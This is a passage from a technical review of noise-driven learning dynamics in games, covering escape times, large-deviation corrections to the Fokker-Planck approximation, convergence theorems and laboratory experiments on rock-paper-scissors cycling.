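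We can also estimate the escape time at the threshold. To first order, deterministic motion leaves the distance from the equilibrium unchanged, and each update adds 4β²/(9N) to the expected squared distance. Reaching a distance of 0.1 should therefore take about 2.25N updates. Players overshoot the boundary by more when batches are small, which lengthens those escapes relative to the formula and could explain an exponent slightly below one.

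The fit was worse for the network game, with an exponent of about 1.3 at its threshold, based on 20 runs per point. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the continuous-time approximation and higher-order terms in the expansion.

Galla's 2009 paper had already reported linear scaling at the threshold, but it reverses the other two cases, giving slower than linear growth in the stable phase. The later simulations and the formula both support the order given here. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) proves a bound for a related family of learning rules in harmonic games, a class that includes rock-paper-scissors. The mean time to escape from a region away from the edges is at most a constant divided by the noise variance. Sampling error has variance proportional to 1/N, so its bound is proportional to N.

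### Switching between two stable outcomes

When there are two stable states, escape from one can end in the other. The Hawk-Dove players with λ = 0.02 have two stable states, one for each assignment of roles, and with finite batches they will occasionally switch roles. The linear formula can't give the waiting time between switches, because the players must reach the boundary between the two states, where the linear approximation no longer holds.

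*Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, by Geng and colleagues, studies a case that is easier to solve. Its Q-learners play the Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. In the paper's test, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 2. The learners are ε-greedy, so they choose the action with the higher estimated value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise pick one at random.

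Let z be the estimated value of cooperating minus that of defecting. A learner mostly cooperates when z is positive and mostly defects when it is negative, so switching means crossing zero. While z keeps its sign, behaviour doesn't change, and z moves towards a constant Δ, the average payoff difference under that behaviour. Geng and colleagues approximate each side by

$$dz=(\Delta-z)\,ds+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{N}}\;\sigma\,dW$$

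where α is the learning rate and s is α times the number of updates. This is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, and its mean time to reach zero from Δ grows as

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{N\Delta^2}{\alpha\,\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The switching rate is roughly the inverse of this time, so it falls exponentially with batch size.

The test used α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, from which we calculate Δ = −0.85 and σ² = 15.25 in the defecting state, and Δ = 1.85 and σ² = 1.75 in the cooperating state. The exponents are then 0.47N for leaving defection and 19.6N for leaving cooperation. Defection is easier to leave because z starts closer to zero and is noisier there. Most of the noise comes from the action that the learner rarely tries, since each batch contains few samples of it. The payoff from that action varies more in the defecting state, where the action is cooperation and the payoff is 0 or 4, than in the cooperating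 state, where the action is defection and the payoff is 1 or 2.

In 100 simulated runs that started in defection, learners moved to cooperation faster when batches were smaller and kept defecting when batches were large. These runs confirm the direction of the effect but don't test the exponent. The formula assumes that each batch contains many exploratory moves, which at ε = 0.1 requires N well above 20. But at N = 40 the formula already predicts a wait of about 700 million updates, far too long to check by direct simulation.

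Geng and colleagues conclude that when exploration is rare, the learners spend more time cooperating than defecting if cooperation is risk-dominant. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation is risk-dominant when it is the better choice against a partner who cooperates half the time. But their formulas give a weaker condition. With payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, cooperation isn't risk-dominant, yet the formulas still predict more time in cooperation.

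They also simulated a repeated donation game, in which each player can give up some payoff to benefit the other. Learners with batches of 64 started by defecting and moved to win-stay, lose-shift, the cooperative strategy that Barfuss and Meylahn found noise favours. Exploration fell from 100% to 1% during these runs, so it probably helped as well.

Barfuss and Meylahn's results fit the idea that noise selects the state that is hardest to leave. The share of runs in win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily, while the shares in the other two stable strategies first rose and then fell. But escape doesn't seem to have been rare, because runs took on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach high cooperation, which is only a few dozen updates with batches of 2,048 or 4,096.

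Barfuss and Meylahn also tried ten batch sizes from 1,000 to 10,000, with several learning and exploration rates. For many combinations, nearly every run ended in win-stay, lose-shift, but batch size had no consistent effect. This is less surprising given that every run lasted two million rounds, so larger batches made each update less noisy and also left fewer updates in which to escape. Among the better settings of the other parameters, cooperation was common and appeared quickly with batches of 3,000 to 5,000. Too much exploration (ε = 0.3) kept cooperation low. Barfuss and Meylahn had no formal theory of the noise, and the diffusion model of Geng and colleagues covers only the simpler one-shot game.

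### Why Gaussian noise misjudges rare events

The formulas so far treat sampling error as Gaussian. The central limit theorem justifies this for typical errors but not for very large ones. Suppose Bob plays each of two actions half the time and Alice sees N moves. The probability that at least 80% of them are the same given action falls as $e^{-0.193N}$, where the exponent comes from

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}=0.193$$

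A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives an exponent of 0.3²/(2 × 0.25) = 0.180. N multiplies the small difference between the two exponents, so at N = 1,000 the Gaussian probability is too high by a factor of about 3 × 10⁵. For 55% instead of 80%, the exponents are so close that the error at N = 1,000 is below 1%.

Escape times have the same problem because they depend on rare events. In *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, Doering, Sargsyan and Sander compared the Fokker-Planck equation with an exact formula for the time until a disease dies out. In their model, infected people recover at rate 1 and infect others at a rate that must exceed 1 for the disease to persist. We calculate from their formulas that, for a population of 1,000, the Fokker-Planck time is about 2% too short at an infection rate of 1.2 and too short by a factor of about 55 at a rate of 2. Further from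 the threshold, they found errors of around 10⁷.

### Large-deviation methods

The usual repair is the WKB method, named after Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin, who developed it for quantum mechanics. Assaf and Meerson (2016), in *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations*, explain how it works for a population of size M. Let x be the fraction of one type, and let $Mt_+(x)$ and $Mt_-(x)$ be the rates at which its number rises and falls by one. Now write the long-run probability of x as

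$$P(x)\approx e^{-MS(x)}$$

and look for S instead of P. A change of one individual moves x by 1/M and multiplies P by $e^{\mp p}$, where p is the slope of S. This factor doesn't approach one as M grows, so a Taylor expansion of P fails even though each step is tiny. Substituting the exponential form into the master equation and keeping the largest terms gives

$$t_+(e^{p}-1)+t_-(e^{-p}-1)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\ln\frac{t_-}{t_+}$$

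The Fokker-Planck equation amounts to replacing $e^{\pm p}-1$ with $\pm p+p^2/2$, which gives

$$p=\frac{2(t_--t_+)}{t_-+t_+}$$

If falls are twice as frequent as rises, the exact slope is 0.69 and the Fokker-Planck slope is 0.67. If they are ten times as frequent, the slopes are 2.30 and 1.64. The escape time grows as $e^{M\Delta S}$, where ΔS is the height of the barrier, to which each slope contributes. The Fokker-Planck equation therefore underestimates the barrier in populations that change one individual at a time.

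The two slopes agree when the rates are nearly equal all the way to the barrier, which happens near a bifurcation. Doering and colleagues found that the Fokker-Planck equation gives correct extinction times only if the equilibrium fraction infected is smaller than about $M^{-1/3}$. It can therefore be accurate very near the threshold, even though the linear noise approximation breaks down there. In both cases, accuracy depends on how far the system has to travel and how strong a drift it has to overcome.

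With several variables, WKB gives equations for the most likely escape route, which researchers usually have to solve numerically. The leading-order result leaves out the factor in front of the exponential, but Assaf and Meerson report that it is usually much more accurate than the Fokker-Planck result. *Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using Experience Weighted Attraction Learning* (Nicole and Sollich, 2017) combines Fokker-Planck equations with large-deviation methods to work out how traders learn to divide themselves between markets. Simulations of many traders confirmed the results.

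### Does slow learning remove the error?

In evolving populations, the Fokker-Planck approximation does improve when payoffs matter less. *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection* (Mobilia and Assaf, 2009) studies coordination games in which w is now the strength of selection, or how much payoffs affect reproduction. The linearised Fokker-Planck equation predicts fixation probabilities accurately only if w is much smaller than $M^{-1/2}$. With 100 individuals, the error was about 7% at w = 0.1 but exponentially large at w = 0.75. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) extends the comparison to the full Fokker-Planck equation. Expanding the two slopes above suggests that the full equation stays accurate for w up to about $M^{-1/3}$, the same power that Doering and colleagues found.

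A small β doesn't do the same for Alice and Bob. Weak selection reduces the drift in a population but leaves the noise from births and deaths almost unchanged, so a slight excess of lucky events is enough to overcome the drift. In the learning model, β scales the effects of both expected payoffs and sampling errors, so when β is small, Alice's samples have to be just as biased as before, and for more rounds.

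We can see this by applying WKB to the scaled attractions $Q_k=\beta A_k$. For small β, the probability takes the form $e^{-(N/\beta)S(Q)}$. With $p_k$ as the slope of S in the direction of $Q_k$, the equation for S is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\sum_k p_kQ_k+\ln\sum_j y_j\,e^{\sum_k p_ka_{kj}}+\text{Bob's terms}=0$$

The Fokker-Planck equation keeps the first two terms in the expansion of the logarithm in powers of p. These terms contain the mean and variance of the payoffs. If β falls while λ/β stays fixed, this equation doesn't change, so the error in S doesn't either. But the factor N/β in front of S grows, so the error in the probability grows too.

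Suppose Bob chooses between Hawk and Dove by tossing a fair coin and never adapts, and let λ/β be 0.1. Luck alone can lead Alice to play Hawk 92% of the time if it gives her the attractions she would develop if Bob played Dove in 75% of rounds indefinitely. We calculate that the probability of this falls as $e^{-0.275N/\lambda}$, while the Fokker-Planck equation gives $e^{-0.250N/\lambda}$. With N = 1, the Fokker-Planck probability is too high by a factor of about 12 at β = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁰ at β = 0.01.

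Lowering β with λ fixed is no better. Once λ/β reaches 0.3, even an endless run of Doves wouldn't raise Alice's attraction to Hawk enough for her to get to 92%, but the Gaussian approximation still gives this outcome a positive probability.

Escape can also be more likely than the Gaussian theory predicts. In the Stag Hunt test, a learner in the defecting state tries cooperation only occasionally, and the partner cooperates at the same time in 5% of those cases, giving a payoff of 4 instead of 0. This payoff distribution has a long upper tail, so a few coincidences can make cooperation look attractive. If we hold the number of exploratory moves at its average and apply WKB, the exponent for leaving defection drops from 0.47N to about 0.22N. At N = 40, that shortens the predicted wait by a factor of roughly 20,000.

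Lowering the learning rate doesn't reduce the discrepancy either, because both exponents are proportional to 1/α. The discrepancy grows as exploration becomes rarer, although that is the limit in which Geng and colleagues state their simplest formula. Their conclusion that cooperation lasts longer than defection in this game still holds after the correction, because the same method gives an exponent of about 15N for leaving cooperation, far above the one for leaving defection.

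## What has been proved about the deterministic and diffusion limits

Theorems support the Gaussian approximation for typical behaviour, but it misjudges rare events. Most of these theorems hold over a fixed span of time as the noise becomes small. Fewer results cover players who face noise of a fixed size indefinitely, and without memory loss the outcomes in these two cases can be opposite.

### Approximation over a fixed time

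Thomas Kurtz proved the basic results in the 1970s for density-dependent Markov chains. In these chains, a population of size M changes through individual random events, and each type of event has a rate equal to M times a function of the population fractions. The copying model with rates $T_\pm$ is an example. Kurtz's *Strong approximation theorems for density dependent Markov chains* (1978) contains a theorem that the random fractions converge to the solution of the deterministic equation as M grows, under very general conditions. Kurtz also proved that the difference between the fractions and this solution, multiplied by $\sqrt M$, approaches a Gaussian process that obeys the linear Langevin equation. This result states the first correction in van Kampen's expansion as a limit theorem. *Central Limit Theorems and Diffusion Approximations for Multiscale Markov Chain Models* cites van Kampen's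 1961 paper alongside Kurtz's as early results of this type.

According to *Strong approximation of density dependent Markov chains on bounded domains* (2017), the diffusion approximation fails if the process has a non-negligible chance of reaching the edge of its state space. A population of ideas can reach that edge, but logit learners cannot.

The other restriction is the fixed time span. Small errors can grow exponentially along a deterministic trajectory, so a general proof requires fixing the span first and then taking M large enough. Near a stable equilibrium, errors shrink instead, and the approximation stays accurate for much longer. Prodhomme (2020), in *Strong Gaussian approximation of metastable density-dependent Markov chains on large time scales*, proved that the time before the Gaussian approximation's error reaches ε is at least of order $e^{VM\varepsilon}$, where V is a positive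 constant and ε is small. Typical fluctuations have size $1/\sqrt M$. If ε is a tenth of that size, the exponent is proportional to $\sqrt M$, so quadrupling the population squares the guaranteed time. For a large population, this is long enough for many quasi-cycles.

Alice and Bob update at set times from N sampled moves, so their learning isn't a density-dependent chain, but the same two results can be proved directly. If one update enlarges a difference in attractions by at most a factor L, then after τ updates the gap between the players' attractions and the deterministic map's is at most $1+L+\dots+L^{\tau-1}$ times the largest error in any one batch. For a fixed number of updates, this gap goes to zero as $1/\sqrt N$. Linearising each update then gives Gaussian fluctuations, by the central limit theorem. The expansion is therefore correct in the limit of large batches for any fixed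 number of updates, with or without memory loss.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved a similar result for learners who update after every round but change their behaviour only slightly each time. They used a version of Bush and Mosteller's stochastic learning theory from the 1950s. In the simplest form, known as Cross learning, a player who chooses action k and earns a payoff r between 0 and 1 raises its probability by $\theta(1-x_k)r$, and lowers the probability of every other action h by $\theta x_h r$. If $\pi_k$ is the expected payoff of action k, the average change in its probability is

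$$\theta\Big[x_k(1-x_k)\pi_k-\sum_{h\ne k}x_hx_k\pi_h\Big]=\theta x_k\Big(\pi_k-\sum_h x_h\pi_h\Big)$$

which is θ times the right side of the replicator equation. As θ goes to zero, the player needs about 1/θ rounds to change noticeably, and chance averages out over those rounds. The random process therefore follows the replicator equation over any fixed span of rescaled time.

*Homogenization of Multi-Agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-State Markov Games* (Kerzreho, 2025) extends this kind of result to games in which the players' actions change the state. The state jumps at every step however slowly the players learn, so Kerzreho splits time into blocks that are short enough for the players' behaviour to stay nearly constant and long enough for the state to take its values in their usual proportions. In the limit, the players' learning follows a differential equation that averages their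 updates over those proportions. The theorem requires that the state's past soon stops affecting it, which some exploration can ensure, and that choice probabilities vary smoothly with the learned values. It therefore doesn't cover the ε-greedy learners of Barfuss and Meylahn, whose choice probabilities change abruptly.

Kerzreho's error bound is of order $\alpha^{1/5}$, where α is the learning rate, so making the bound ten times smaller requires a learning rate 100,000 times smaller. Fluctuations normally have size $\alpha^{1/2}$, which is far smaller than the bound when α is small. The theorem therefore supports the deterministic equation, but its bound is too large to confirm anything about cycles driven by noise.

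### Why the order of limits matters

In rock-paper-scissors, the players' strategies follow closed orbits under the replicator equation. Cross learners follow such an orbit for any given number of turns if θ is small enough. But if play continues with θ fixed, both players end up at pure strategies.

We can prove this in a few lines when all payoffs are positive, say 1 for a win, 2/3 for a tie and 1/3 for a loss. At any moment Alice has an action with a probability of at least one third. Each time she plays it, the combined probability of her other actions shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − θ/3. The chance that she never plays anything else is therefore at least

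$$\prod_{n=0}^{\infty}\Big[1-\tfrac23\big(1-\tfrac\theta3\big)^n\Big]$$

This is positive, because the terms subtracted from one have a finite sum. The same holds for Bob. At every moment there is at least some fixed positive chance that neither player will ever change action again, so this eventually happens if play continues forever. They can lock in even when Alice plays rock and Bob plays paper, because Alice's small payoff still reinforces rock and she never finds out what scissors would have earned.

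The two limits can also produce long phases that look like final outcomes. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) found that under a related learning rule, fast learners quickly reach their long-run behaviour, while slow learners first pass through two temporary regimes.

Alice and Bob can't lock in this way because they learn from the payoffs of all three actions, but without memory loss they don't stay near a closed orbit either. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, analysed exactly their rule with λ = 0 and a batch of one. For zero-sum games with an equilibrium that gives every action a positive, rational probability, they proved that the share of time spent in any region away from the edges goes to zero. After the players leave such a region, the expected time until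 they return is infinite. With two players, nearly all play is eventually close to pure strategies. The players don't settle on one, because if Alice keeps playing rock, Bob's attraction to paper keeps rising.

The proof uses a distance from equilibrium. For rock-paper-scissors, this distance is one third of H, and sampling error raises H on average at any finite batch size, so the same argument should work for larger batches.

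Slower learners follow the deterministic equation for more cycles, but at any given β they eventually leave it, which is consistent with the fixed-time theorems. Suppose Alice and Bob start at the centre with λ = 0 and N = 1. Each update adds 2β²/27 to the variance of each probability and nothing removes it, so the standard deviation reaches 20 percentage points after about 0.54/β² updates. A cycle takes 10.9/β updates, so this is about half a cycle at β = 0.1, five cycles at β = 0.01 and 50 at β = 0.001.

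*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* contains a continuous-time counterpart in which players also keep a running total of payoffs without forgetting, but the disturbances are Gaussian. Besides bounding the time to leave a region away from the edges, the paper proves that in harmonic games such as rock-paper-scissors, the expected distance from equilibrium grows without limit and the mean time to return to such a region is infinite. Individual trajectories can still return, much as a random walk can return to its starting point despite an infinite mean return time.

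These proofs assume that the noise never vanishes, but sampling error vanishes when the opponent plays a pure strategy. The theorems therefore describe Alice and Bob best in the interior of the strategy space, while Bailey and colleagues' result better describes what happens at the edges.

The same paper also proves that, in any game, each player comes close to some pure strategy in finite time. But the bound on this time is so large that players could fluctuate around a mixed equilibrium for the whole of any experiment without contradicting the theorem. For a player with three actions to get within 1% of a pure strategy, the exponent in the bound is 40,000 times a factor that depends on the noise.

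The paper also compares three ways of adding noise to the replicator equation. When noise enters through the scores players keep, a single strategy profile is stable only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning any player who deviates alone does worse. When noise enters through imitation of other players, every pure strategy is stable in any game if the noise is strong enough. Two models with the same deterministic limit can therefore have different long-run outcomes, because noise adds small drifts that the linear theory omits.

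### Learners whose steps never shrink

Stochastic approximation is the theory of update rules in which each step combines an average direction with noise. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the later noise adds up to less and less, and the process can converge to a stable point, in which case any quasi-cycles die out. The steps shrink this way, for example, when players weight all past rounds equally, because each new round then counts for less. Alice's memory loss keeps the weight of the latest batch constant, so her play keeps fluctuating.

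When the step size is constant, long-run results usually describe how long a process stays near an attractor of the deterministic equation and how much time it spends in each region. Benaïm and Weibull's *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* shows that a large population enters the neighbourhood of an attractor and stays there for a time that grows exponentially with the population's size. Ianni's *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement* proves a stronger result near a strict Nash equilibrium, where the approximation error for a class of reinforcement rules stays uniformly small over any length of time. The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors isn't strict, so this result doesn't apply to Alice and Bob.

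We can prove that Alice and Bob's play approaches a unique stationary distribution at any finite batch size, as long as λ is above zero. The proof uses two copies of the pair that start with different attractions, with moves drawn so that the copies agree as often as possible. Whenever they agree, both copies add the same payoffs, so the difference between their attractions is multiplied by 1 − λ. Memory loss also keeps the attractions bounded, so every move's probability stays above a positive minimum (about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the long run at β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01). Because each agreement also makes the next one more likely, the copies always have at least some fixed chance of agreeing from then on. They have that chance again after any disagreement, so they eventually converge, and the long-run distribution doesn't depend on where they started.

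This argument also works below the stability threshold, where the stationary distribution can be a ring around an unstable fixed point, but quasi-cycles require the distribution to concentrate near a stable fixed point. By a standard result for constant steps, as the steps become small, the distribution concentrates on states to which solutions of the deterministic equation keep returning. In continuous-time rock-paper-scissors with memory loss, the centre is the only such state, because H falls everywhere else. The calculation is therefore sound for slow learners with λ/β fixed. For large batches at a fixed β, we would also have to rule out other attractors of the map, which could exist just above the threshold, where large opposite swings can grow.

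Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, proved a long-run result for Cross learning with mutation. After each round, every probability also moves a fraction θν of the way towards a fixed mixed strategy c, which gives the deterministic limit

$$\dot x_k=x_k\Big(\pi_k-\sum_h x_h\pi_h\Big)+\nu(c_k-x_k)$$

The mutation term stabilises the interior fixed point in zero-sum games, as memory loss does for Alice. Bauer and colleagues proved convergence to this equation over a fixed time. They also proved that in stable games, a class that includes zero-sum games, the learners return infinitely often to any neighbourhood of the equilibrium, provided the step size θ and ν are small enough for that neighbourhood. The step size doesn't have to shrink over time.

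The theorem doesn't show that the learners stay there, and players on a noisy limit cycle could also pass near the middle infinitely often. The theorem is therefore compatible with quasi-cycles but is weak evidence for them. Bauer and colleagues have no proof for a second version of the algorithm, which uses the logit rule. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors with three strategies, both versions approached the equilibrium from all ten starting points. With nine strategies, only the version with the proof did so reliably. Both failed in three-player matching pennies and seemed to approach a periodic orbit instead.

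### Games that scatter players and games that hold them

Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, identify a condition that separates drift from lasting fluctuations. Let v(x) list how each player's payoff changes with that player's own action when the joint action is x. A game is strongly monotone if, for some μ > 0 and all x and x′,

$$(x'-x)\cdot\big(v(x')-v(x)\big)\le-\mu\,|x'-x|^2$$

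and null-monotone if the left side is always zero. Zero-sum matrix games are null-monotone. In continuous time with noise that never vanishes, Lotidis and colleagues proved that learners in null-monotone games drift away from an interior equilibrium and have no stationary distribution in the interior. In strongly monotone games with an interior equilibrium, a stationary distribution exists, and its spread is proportional to the size of the noise.

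In two of their examples, each player chooses a number. The first player's payoff is $-x_1x_2$ in one game and $(x_2^2-x_1^2)/2$ in the other, and the second player's payoff is the negative of the first's. Without noise, learning circles the origin in the first game and moves straight to it in the second. With noise, learning drifts endlessly in the first game and settles into a stable distribution without cycles in the second.

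Now add μ times the second payoff to the first. Learning follows

$$\dot x_1=-\mu x_1-x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=x_1-\mu x_2$$

which is a damped spiral. Noise with variance σ² per unit of time keeps it going, with a long-run variance of σ²/(2μ) in each coordinate. This is a quasi-cycle when μ is small, and it turns into unlimited drift as μ goes to zero.

Memory loss changes rock-paper-scissors in the same way. Suppose Alice forgets nothing but receives a bonus of λ/β times the entropy of her strategy. The derivative of this bonus with respect to $x_k$ is $-(\lambda/\beta)(\ln x_k+1)$. Under the logit rule, $\ln x_k$ equals $Q_k$ minus a term that is the same for every action, so the bonus changes her behaviour exactly as the forgetting term −(λ/β)Q does. The bonus makes the game strongly monotone with μ = λ/β.

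The theorems for strongly monotone games don't apply directly to Alice and Bob. They assume payoffs with bounded curvature, but the entropy bonus becomes infinitely steep at the edges, although memory loss keeps the players from reaching them. The theorem for learners who update in steps also requires noise with a smooth distribution, while the error from a batch of N moves can take only finitely many values. Its bound on the spread includes a term that doesn't depend on the noise, so it doesn't establish that swings shrink as $1/\sqrt N$. None of these results predicts a frequency, which has to come from the Jacobian.

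The table compares the theorems on the features that matter for Alice and Bob.

| Theorem | Memory loss or a similar pull | Sampled moves | Long run | Bearing on quasi-cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtz | Allowed | Random events in a population | No | Supports Gaussian fluctuations |
| Börgers and Sarin | No | Yes, one round at a time | No | Supports only the deterministic limit |
| Kerzreho | Allowed | Yes, one round at a time | No | Supports only the deterministic limit |
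| Bailey and colleagues | No | Yes, one round at a time | Yes | Rules out lasting quasi-cycles at λ = 0 |
| *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* | No | No, Gaussian noise | Yes | Limits them at λ = 0 |
| Lotidis and colleagues | Yes, through strong monotonicity | No, smooth noise | Yes | Supports fluctuations of limited size |
| Bauer and colleagues | Yes, mutation | Yes, one round at a time | Repeated visits only | Compatible |

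### How forgetting balances the drift

The measure H shows how drift at λ = 0 and quasi-cycles at higher λ come from the same noise. Let |u|² be the sum of the squared deviations of one player's three probabilities from one third, averaged over Alice and Bob. For small deviations H is 4.5|u|², and its average change per update has three parts:

$$\Delta H\approx\frac{\beta^2}{N}+\frac32\beta^2|u|^2-9\lambda|u|^2$$

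The first two parts are the familiar outward pushes from sampling error and discrete steps, and the third is the pull of forgetting, which is absent at λ = 0. When λ is above the stability threshold of about β²/6, the pull grows faster with distance than the push from discrete steps, and the three parts cancel on average at

$$|u|^2=\frac{\beta^2}{9N(\lambda-\beta^2/6)}$$

Dividing by three gives the variance of a single probability. At β = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and N = 10, the standard deviation is 6.7 percentage points, the same as in the linear noise approximation.

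## Cycles in laboratory play by people

Experiments with people rarely last more than a few hundred rounds, and they record moves, not probabilities. Researchers have nonetheless found that groups cycle in the direction learning models predict. Most of these experiments used groups with changing opponents, not fixed pairs like Alice and Bob.

### Rock-paper-scissors in groups of six

Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013), in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, divided 72 students into 12 groups of six, and each group played 300 rounds. A computer paired the players at random in every round. After each round, each player saw only their own payoff and the two moves in their pair. A win paid 2 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0.

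The numbers of players choosing rock, paper and scissors define a point in a triangle, with equal numbers at the centre. To count cycles, Xu and colleagues drew a line, often called a tripwire, from the centre to one edge. They added one to the count whenever the group crossed the line in the direction from rock to paper to scissors, and subtracted one when it crossed the other way. A step that started or ended on the line counted as half a crossing.

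The subtraction matters because six people who choose at random also circle the centre, equally often in each direction. We estimate that after 300 rounds such a group would typically have completed about four more cycles in one direction than in the other, so the result from a single group is weak evidence. The 12 groups averaged 8.5 net cycles in the predicted direction, or 0.029 per round, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.048. Three of the 12 had more cycles in the opposite direction. The average became statistically significant only after about 150 rounds.

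Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, used the same design with 360 students in 60 groups and varied a, the payoff for a win. The groups with a = 2 appear to be the 2013 groups measured again. They replaced the tripwire with the angle through which the group turns around the centre in each round, so nearly every step contributes to the count. They dropped one group whose players rarely changed action.

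| Payoff for a win (a) | Cash for a win, in yuan | Net cycles per round | Conditional response model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.031 ± 0.006 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.027 ± 0.008 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.031 ± 0.008 | 0.030 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.022 ± 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.018 ± 0.007 | 0.017 |

The ± values are standard errors. Of the 59 remaining groups, 48 cycled in the predicted direction. Cycling was slightly faster in the second half of play for every value of a, so the cycling wasn't just an effect of starting the game. Under the replicator equation, the equilibrium is unstable when a is below 2 and stable when a is above 2, but the groups cycled in both cases.

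The last column comes from a model in which a player's next move depends only on whether they just won, tied or lost. Winners tended to repeat their action. When a was 2 or more, losers tended to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent. Alice's attractions change in the same direction, since the action that beats Bob's last move gains the most. The model's good fit is a weak test, because its six probabilities come from the same moves it is fitted to. But it shows that responses to the last round are enough to produce the cycles. If each player's next move depended only on their own last move, the predicted frequency would be close to zero.

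### Why the count doesn't give the period

A group with 0.029 net cycles per round gains one net cycle about every 35 rounds, but its power spectrum need not have a peak at that period.

Xu and colleagues reproduced their count with a logit model in which players respond only to the whole group's moves in the previous round. They chose β = 0.20 to match the measured frequency. Without memory of earlier rounds, a disturbance turns by 90 degrees per round, so the model's natural period is four rounds, but it also shrinks to 12% of its size each round. We calculate that the spectrum is nearly flat, only 5% higher at a period of four rounds than at zero frequency.

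Suppose instead that the six players learn as Alice does. Exactly one other player sees each move, so near the centre the group's average strategy follows

$$\bar u(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,\bar u(t)+\frac{\beta}{3}P\,w(t)$$

where $\bar u$ is the displacement of the average strategy from one third each, and w is the displacement of the moves that the six players actually made. Since P acts as a quarter turn and a stretch by √3, the moves in one round have a correlation of β/√3 with the moves in the next round at right angles to them. For roughly Gaussian fluctuations, a weak correlation ρ of this kind turns the group by ρ/4 of a full circle per round on average, so

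$$\text{net cycles per round}\approx\frac{\beta}{4\sqrt3}$$

At β = 0.20 this is 0.029, which agrees with the fitted model. The formula doesn't contain λ. With λ = 0.05 the count would be about 0.026 (slightly lower because successive rounds are then more alike), well within the confidence interval. But the spectrum of the moves would have a clear peak at a period of about 47 rounds, five times the level that random choice alone produces. The count is evidence that players respond to each other in the predicted direction, but it doesn't show whether the group has a quasi-cycle with a definite period.

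The five payoff values also allow a test of the formula. For other values of a, the predicted count is proportional to β times the payoff for a win. Wang and colleagues adjusted the exchange rate to keep average earnings the same, so a win paid 1.9 times as much cash at a = 100 as at a = 1.1. With a fixed β, the count should have nearly doubled if people responded to cash, and risen far more if they responded to points. The measured count fell instead, though the drop was not statistically significant. This is moderate evidence that a β estimated at one payoff scale doesn't apply at another.

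### Cycles when players see everything

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, ran 11 sessions with eight people each. Everyone played against the group's average strategy in three-minute periods. Players could choose a mixed strategy directly, and a coloured map showed what every possible mixture would earn against the group. A player's strategy took ten seconds to move from one pure action to another in the "slow" version and moved at once in the "instant" version. Two discrete versions divided each period into 20 rounds, and one allowed only pure actions.

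They compared a game whose equilibrium is stable under standard learning dynamics with one whose equilibrium is unstable. Their rotation index is the number of forward crossings of the tripwire minus the number of backward crossings, divided by the total. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, corrected two errors in the counting program and obtained these averages per period:

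| Game and version | Forward | Backward | Rotation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, slow | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Stable, instant | 25.2 | 5.5 | 0.65 |
| Stable, discrete, mixed | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Stable, discrete, pure | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Unstable, slow | 8.2 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Unstable, instant | 31.9 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Unstable, discrete, mixed | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
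| Unstable, discrete, pure | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.79 |

In the slow version, backward crossings were rare, so the count gives a good estimate of the period, about 21 seconds in the stable game and 22 in the unstable one. Cason and colleagues also estimated frequencies from power spectra, but these estimates were noisy and did not differ significantly between the two games. Their linearised equations explain the lack of difference, since the eigenvalues for the two games have the same imaginary part and differ only in the sign of the real part.

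In the stable game, the cycles should have died out. They shrank in most sessions, but even late in a block the group remained about 0.1 away from the equilibrium.

Whether the discrete versions of the stable game show significant cycles depends on where the tripwire starts. When it starts at the equilibrium, neither version does. Wang and colleagues tried other starting points throughout the strategy space and found one for each version that made the cycles significant (p = 0.035 and 0.028). These p-values are less convincing because they come from a search for favourable starting points. Even from its favourable starting point, the pure version had an index of only 0.14.

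Cason and colleagues also mention that Hoffman and colleagues reported no cycles in an experiment where 30 groups of eight played 100 rounds. The experiment may have been too short, since Xu and colleagues needed 150 rounds.

### Two-action games and public goods

*Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2012) comes closest to testing predicted frequencies. It uses data that Selten and Chmura collected from 864 people in 108 groups, who played 12 variants of matching pennies for 200 rounds. Each group had four people in each role, who played random opponents from the other role. The measured frequencies ranged from 0.007 to 0.060 net cycles per round.

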